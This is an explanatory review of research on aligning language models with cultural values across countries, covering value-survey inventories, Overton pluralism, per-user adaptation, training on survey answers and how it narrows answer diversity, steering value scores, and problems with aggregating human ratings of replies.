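Country alone explained between 7.3 per cent (for Mistral Large) and 27.8 per cent (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in agreement. For the other models, it explained between 15 and 22 per cent, about as much as all 15 traits together or more. Country and traits combined explained between 27.8 and 42.8 per cent, so more than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model.

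Differences in social make-up explain little of the gaps between the countries' averages. When the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same mix of traits, the spread of the averages hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, it fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

Agreement also differed clearly between social groups. On the 0-to-1 agreement scale, people who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who found it hardest to manage. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, which is more than half the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gay rights and gender equality may explain the religious gap, because most models either decline these questions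 or support equal rights.

Country mattered less for most models on the 21 portrait items, and for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models it also explained less relative to the social traits. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. The researchers conclude that nations are not the most important divisions to address if the aim is equal closeness on Schwartz's values.

The share attributed to country may partly be measurement error. Wightman and colleagues cite the 2008 study by Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz as evidence that the questions are comparable across Europe, but scalar invariance failed in that study. Some of the differences between countries may therefore come from translation or from how people use the response scale.

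### Presenting the range of reasonable views

Under Overton pluralism, a model presents every reasonable answer to a question with no established correct one. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time.

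Under this standard, the model no longer has to choose between two groups, but someone has to decide which views to include. Suppose a developer includes any view that at least 10 per cent of people hold. If a country has 1 per cent of the world's population and 60 per cent of its people hold a view that nobody else shares, only 0.6 per cent of people worldwide hold it, so the model would omit it even when talking to people in that country. Applying the threshold within each country would solve this, but it could also let in a local majority's contempt for a minority.

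Sorensen and colleagues allow further restrictions, for example for safety. They also warn of false balance, in which a model presents a poorly supported view as equal to a well-supported one, and suggest that models state how much support each view has.

Developers can train models to present several perspectives. An earlier system combined a main model with several community-specific ones and needed another model to summarise their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do so. But in a review of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani found only four that met their criteria for evidence on Overton pluralism, and all four used an aggregate population. None tested whether a model covers the views of particular countries or subgroups. A value inventory cannot test this either, because it allows only one rating per item.

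### Adapting to each user's values

A model that adapts to its user could in principle be at distance zero from everybody, but it would first have to find out what each user values. If it guesses from nationality, then in the country where 90 per cent rate tradition 5, it assigns the majority's priorities to every member of the minority. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by broad categories can turn into stereotyping.

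Even a model that correctly guesses a user's values can treat someone else unfairly. Suppose a father who prizes obedience asks a chatbot how to make his adult daughter give up her job. A model that adapts to his values helps him at her expense. She may live in the same country and put self-direction first, but she is not the user. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers should rule out some perspectives, and give hate speech as an example. Deciding what else to rule out requires a principle that doesn't come from the user's own values.

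### Principles that people with different values could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles.

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) applies this to two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both goals give too little guidance when several parties are involved, as in the case of the father and daughter, and that both lack the right kind of justification. They propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes and that developers could justify to the people affected.

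By this standard, a model that accurately tells both father and daughter what the law allows could treat them fairly even if its scores on a value inventory were far from both of theirs.

One candidate for a fair process is the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of this idea with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed them on reflection. The researchers attribute this to greater concern for fairness, not to politics or attitudes to risk. Such a study could support a principle for the whole world only if its participants came from many populations and understood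 the exercise in the same way.

Some principles that sound neutral favour one side. "Give people the facts and let them decide for themselves" puts self-direction above conformity, and someone who believes families should decide together could reasonably object. A fair process may therefore end without a principle everyone accepts.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests focusing less on involving people in training and more on holding AI accountable to those it affects. It compares AI to unelected officials, such as those in public health. People have reason to accept these officials' decisions if the officials are under indirect democratic control and can justify their decisions, so that others can contest them. Such accountability works less well across borders, because a user in Jordan has no vote in the country that regulates an American chatbot.

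### Training models on survey answers

Some researchers have trained models on survey answers to bring the models' responses closer to people's. An early attempt, *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023), fine-tuned models, meaning it trained them further on a small, specific dataset, in this case global surveys. The models then answered more like people, but became worse at inferring English moral norms.

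Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested whether such training carries over to another task. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of ten cultures on World Values Survey answers. Then they had models with each adapter judge whether 68,607 texts from all ten cultures were offensive. If the Korean adapter had learned something distinctively Korean, it should have done best on the Korean texts.

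The researchers found no such pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. The average score on the task fell from 30.0 to 28.0 out of 100 in the version already trained to follow instructions. It rose from 23.8 to 27.2 in the base version, which the researchers attribute mainly to fewer unusable replies. The training also changed scores on a test of factual knowledge, which should not depend on culture. The instruction-trained version scored 45.4 on this test before training and between 40.1 and 46.1 afterwards, depending on the adapter.

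To measure cultural distinctiveness, Adilazuarda and colleagues divided the score of each culture's own adapter by the best adapter's score on that culture, and averaged the results. The instruction-trained Llama scored 0.76 with survey data alone and 0.89 with added descriptions of everyday situations and norms. But ten identical adapters would get a perfect score of 1, so a high score, such as the 0.92 of a Qwen model, does not show that the adapters learned different cultures.

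### Accuracy at the expense of diversity

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, examined how survey training affects disagreement within countries. Ziaei gave models short descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries, including their general position on the axes of the cultural map, and had the models predict the respondents' answers. Ziaei trained some of the models on 15 questions and tested them on six others.

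The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3 70B. Training raised its share of exactly correct answers from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, but the spread of its answers, measured by standard deviation, fell from 64 to 50 per cent of the human spread. The trained model kept 70 to 87 per cent of the spread in rich Western countries but only 11 per cent in Nigeria, where its answers were almost all the same.

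A model that always gives its most likely answer should narrow the spread of answers somewhat. If two Nigerians with the same description answer 2 and 5, the model gives the same answer for both. Sampling answers from the model's own probabilities should restore the spread if those probabilities are accurate. When Ziaei tried this, the spread rose only from 50 to 51 per cent, so the model gave the rarer answers too little probability.

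A model can score well on accuracy through such stereotyping. Always choosing each country's most common answer to each question would have been right 63.2 per cent of the time, with no disagreement within any country. The problem can also go undetected when using measures of distance. The trained model's answers were less diverse than before, but they were closer to the human distributions because the improvement in their typical position outweighed the loss of diversity.

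Much of the narrowing happens before any survey training. Answers from the base model behind Tulu 3 had 122 per cent of the spread of human answers. The first stage of ordinary instruction training cut this to 59 per cent and improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

Ziaei tried two remedies. Rewarding a smaller model for matching the distribution of answers instead reduced its spread from 73 to 21 per cent. Mixing in some answers from an unaligned model raised the spread of the trained Tulu model from 51 to 62 per cent on a separate set of answers, but the figure for Nigeria was only 36 per cent.

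### Steering models toward chosen values

Zhang and colleagues tried to change models' scores on Schwartz's ten values. They gave each of 242 World Values Survey questions a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for each value. A question about the importance of religion, for example, might have a weight of +1 for tradition and 0 for power. A model's score for a value is the weighted sum of its expected answers.

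They then compared four ways of changing a score, ordered from least to most resource-intensive: rewording the prompt, asking the model to reason step by step, fine-tuning it, and continuing its initial training on new text. They counted a method as effective if it moved the score by about as much as two countries typically differ on that value.

They used this method to predict the least demanding effective option for each value in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. On a second dataset, 14 of their 20 predictions were correct. A prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always predicting "prompt" would have been more accurate. The results for the value "power" in Qwen are also inconsistent. In the text, it is easy to change by prompting, from 0.44 to 0.85, but in the tables it needs fine-tuning.

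Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that developers can change a model's value scores, often with little effort. They measured success by the scores and by how consistently the model answered, so the experiments do not show that its behaviour changes accordingly. They also aimed for a very high or low score on one value at a time rather than trying to match a population's value profile.

Yehudai and colleagues also measured behaviour only by questionnaire when they prompted models to adopt a value. The links between values and behaviour resembled those in people more closely in some models than in others, with average correlations from 0.46 to 0.68.

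When the researchers gave the models a completed PVQ-40 instead of a description of the value, the average correlation with the human pattern fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire, but a large Qwen model's correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Questionnaire answers are therefore an unreliable way to convey values, even to models that respond well to a plain description.

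### How a questionnaire's errors become training targets

If an inventory omits a value, training a model toward the inventory's scores does not directly affect how the model treats that value. A model could match China's scores perfectly on an inventory that omits filial piety and still give advice that ignores duties to parents.

Intercept errors are harder to notice. Suppose an inventory misstates a population's level of a value by e points and the model's level by m points. Training that makes the two scores equal leaves this gap between the true levels:

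model − population = e − m

In the earlier example, a misleading item about customs made country B's average for tradition 0.30 points too low. If the model's own score is accurate, a model trained to match B will give tradition 0.30 points less weight than people in B do, even though the inventory shows a distance of zero. Errors in the model's score also matter. If ordinary training has inflated its benevolence score by one point without changing its behaviour, matching the population's score leaves its actual benevolence one point too low.

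Such errors only distort an auditor's verdict until a model is trained toward the survey scores, after which they can also affect the replies that users receive. Auditors cannot find them with the same inventory, because the model has learned to match that inventory's scores. They need a different kind of test, ideally one that people from the population help to design. The threshold Zhang and colleagues use has a related weakness. It comes from differences between countries' scores, so a change that counts as meaningful may be no larger than the effect of a translation error.

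### Asking people to judge replies directly

Researchers can avoid value inventories by asking people directly about AI. Wightman and colleagues point to two projects that do this. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Kirk and colleagues collected preferences about language models' replies from participants of many countries and backgrounds. Liemt and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about the values and cultural representation they expect from AI. PRISM records reactions to actual output, while the survey can reveal wishes that no current model meets.

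Judging replies has two advantages over comparing inventory scores. The model doesn't have to fill in a questionnaire designed for people, and a participant can mark down a reply for ignoring duties to parents even if no researcher listed filial piety as a value. The choice of topics still matters, because participants can only catch such omissions if the conversations touch on those subjects.

Differences in scale use can recur whenever people rate replies with numbers. Suppose three people rate two replies from 0 to 100:

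| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person from country A | 90 | 10 |
| First person from country B | 45 | 55 |
| Second person from country B | 45 | 55 |
| Average | 60 | 40 |

Reply 1 has the higher average, although two of the three people prefer Reply 2. The person from A may feel more strongly, or may just use the ends of the scale more. If a developer trains a model on the averages, people who give extreme ratings have more influence over it.

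Asking people only which reply they prefer removes this effect, and Reply 2 wins by two to one, but it also discards any real difference in how strongly they feel. Neither format corrects a problem with a particular reply, such as a translation that makes it sound ruder in one language than in another. To test for invariance, people in several countries would need to rate the same translated replies, just as they answer the same items in a value survey.

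Developers also have to decide how to combine the judgements. Sorensen and colleagues note that training on human feedback is usually based on the assumption that a model should fit the average preference. If 60 per cent of participants want replies that defer to tradition and 40 per cent do not, the developer still has to choose among the standards of fairness, even after collecting their preferences directly.
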